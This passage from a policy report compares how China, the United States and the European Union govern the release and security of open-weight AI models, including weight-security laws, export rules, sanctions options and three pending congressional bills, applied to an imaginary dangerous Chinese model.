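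The two countries differ more on publication. The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The exemption covers sharing an existing open model, but a new model isn't public until its developer posts it. Its first release would therefore apparently need a licence if the model fell under one of the listed technologies. American law requires no export licence for a first release.

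China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the new rules was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

In the imaginary case, China's government would be the only one able to stop the lab before it posted the weights. Whether it did would depend largely on how officials used the simplified procedure. They might approve nearly every open release because these win foreign users for Chinese companies, or they might refuse to approve a model that could just as easily be used to attack Chinese power grids.

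### Must developers secure their weights?

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require some developers to protect their models, and all three have fixed starting dates. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, California's SB 53 is in force and New York's RAISE Act starts in 2027. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 spells out the security duty in the EU's AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code |
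|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | The same thresholds | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Publish and follow a similar framework | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious security breach, under the code |
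| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff, and then to do what it described, but sets no minimum level of security. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by failing to follow an ambitious plan than by following a modest one.

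The law's reporting duty also has a large gap, because unauthorised copying of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a model and used it for espionage, the company might not have to report the theft to California.

Anthropic (2026) proposed closing this gap in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations mainly for the federal government. Developers would have to report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days, whether or not it caused harm. They would also have to test their defences regularly and maintain security that is "robust to external and insider threats", scaled to the harm a theft could do. Anthropic's own ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers, so the proposed duty seems stricter than the security the company claims to achieve.

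The European code is more specific than either state law. Developers that sign it must define which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also track every copy of the weights, encrypt stored copies and limit who can reach them. Meta refused to sign the code, and companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

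The code's security commitment does not cover a model if anyone can download a more capable one. The Commerce Department used the same reasoning in 2025. The commitment also ends when a developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. On weight security, SB 53 likewise covers only unreleased weights. The Chinese lab could therefore post its weights without breaching a duty to guard them. These duties would matter if a thief had stolen the model from an American lab and posted it, because regulators could then ask whether the lab had protected it as promised.

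### May developers publish weights?

Neither the European Union nor the United States bans open-weight release in general. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models from some duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information about how to use it. These developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

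The licence has to be open. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Amazon's Ergo probably doesn't qualify, because large companies need a contract to sell access to it.

The exemption also does not apply to a model that poses systemic risk, however open its licence is. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

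The imaginary model's 2 × 10²⁶ training operations are 20 times the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the lab would lose the exemption as soon as it offered the model in Europe. The Commission could fine the lab, though the money might be hard to collect if the lab had no business in Europe. It could also demand a recall, but that wouldn't delete the files from anyone's computer. A dangerous model trained with fewer operations could be harder to stop in time. Kimi K2's main training run took only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a dangerous model trained with that many would keep the exemption until the Commission decided that it posed systemic risk.

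American policy has mostly been to monitor open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency in the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence on the risks, assess it against agreed warning signs and be ready to act.

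The Trump administration went further in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release to developers, but encourages open models because they help start-ups, researchers and businesses that handle sensitive data. It also says open models have strategic value because they could become global standards. To support academics and start-ups, it proposes better access to computing power.

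Monitoring can prevent harm only if someone can act on the results. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights despite the poor result of the British and American assessment. For the imaginary model, monitoring would help power companies prepare, but no Western government could use it to stop the release.

SB 53 doesn't forbid publishing model weights. It requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks.

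### Banning or sanctioning Chinese models

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made the debate over open weights a debate about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over Moonshot's alleged distillation of Claude Fable. People who talked about "banning" Chinese models meant several different measures, which would have very different effects.

One option was to put Chinese labs on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that companies generally can't supply with American technology without a licence. Listing a lab could make it harder for the lab to buy chips or software, but wouldn't stop an American from downloading a file the lab had already posted.

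Treasury sanctions could bar Americans from doing business with a lab, including paying for its services or signing a commercial licence. It is less clear whether sanctions could bar free downloads of its weights, because the main sanctions law doesn't allow controls on "informational materials", a category meant to protect the exchange of ideas, and no court has decided whether weights belong in it.

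The government could also try using a 2019 executive order on technology from foreign adversaries. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls that order a poor basis for restricting Fable because it targets imports, so it would better suit a Chinese model. The Commerce Department has already used it to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. American cloud companies and model-sharing websites would probably obey a similar ban on a model, but it would not stop a criminal who had saved a copy.

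Congress has concentrated on the government's own purchases. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October. It would bar federal agencies from using or buying certain foreign developers' models, or software that relies on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

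The defence bill also covers derivative models, whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model. A fine-tuned or quantised version of Kimi would still be banned. Distillation counts too, which could create problems for American developers. Thinking Machines' Inkling model learned partly from Kimi K2.5, and whether the Defense Department could use it might depend on what "substantially" means. Weights contain no reliable record of their origin, so officials would often have to trust the developer's account.

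By 15 October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight lab on the Entity List over distillation, and both bills were still proposals. Sacks had suggested that companies' own defences against distillation might reduce the need for immediate government action. Americans could still use Chinese models commercially, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

The Next Web argues that companies are inconsistent in their arguments about restrictions. In June, Anthropic objected that the order against Fable was pointless because other models had the same abilities. In July, defenders of open weights made much the same argument about Chinese models, and Anthropic didn't sign their letter. But Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it could still monitor and withdraw, which is different from publishing one. The argument about alternatives also works only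 if comparable models are available, and in the imaginary case they might not be.

### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

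For open weights, a power to block models is useful mainly before release, so the timing of each proposal's checks matters more than it does for hosted models:

| Proposal | Main difference from the others | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Release stays possible unless the regulator blocks it in time |
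| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | A developer would need permission before posting the weights |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Evaluators could find dangers before release, but the developer might face claims over copies it can't control |

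The MONITOR Act's approach suits weights best, because officials would decide before the weights are released, and a release cannot be reversed. It would also give officials the most power over which open models exist, and a slow or overcautious regulator could push developers towards hosted services. Liability under the SAFE AI Act is a harder question, because a court would have to decide how much responsibility the original developer bears if a user removes a model's safeguards and the altered copy causes unintended damage. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

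An American regulator couldn't place evaluators inside the imaginary lab in China or make it wait for approval. The regulator might be able to stop American companies from hosting the model or selling access to it, depending on how Congress defines a release. The United States would need China's cooperation to prevent the first upload.
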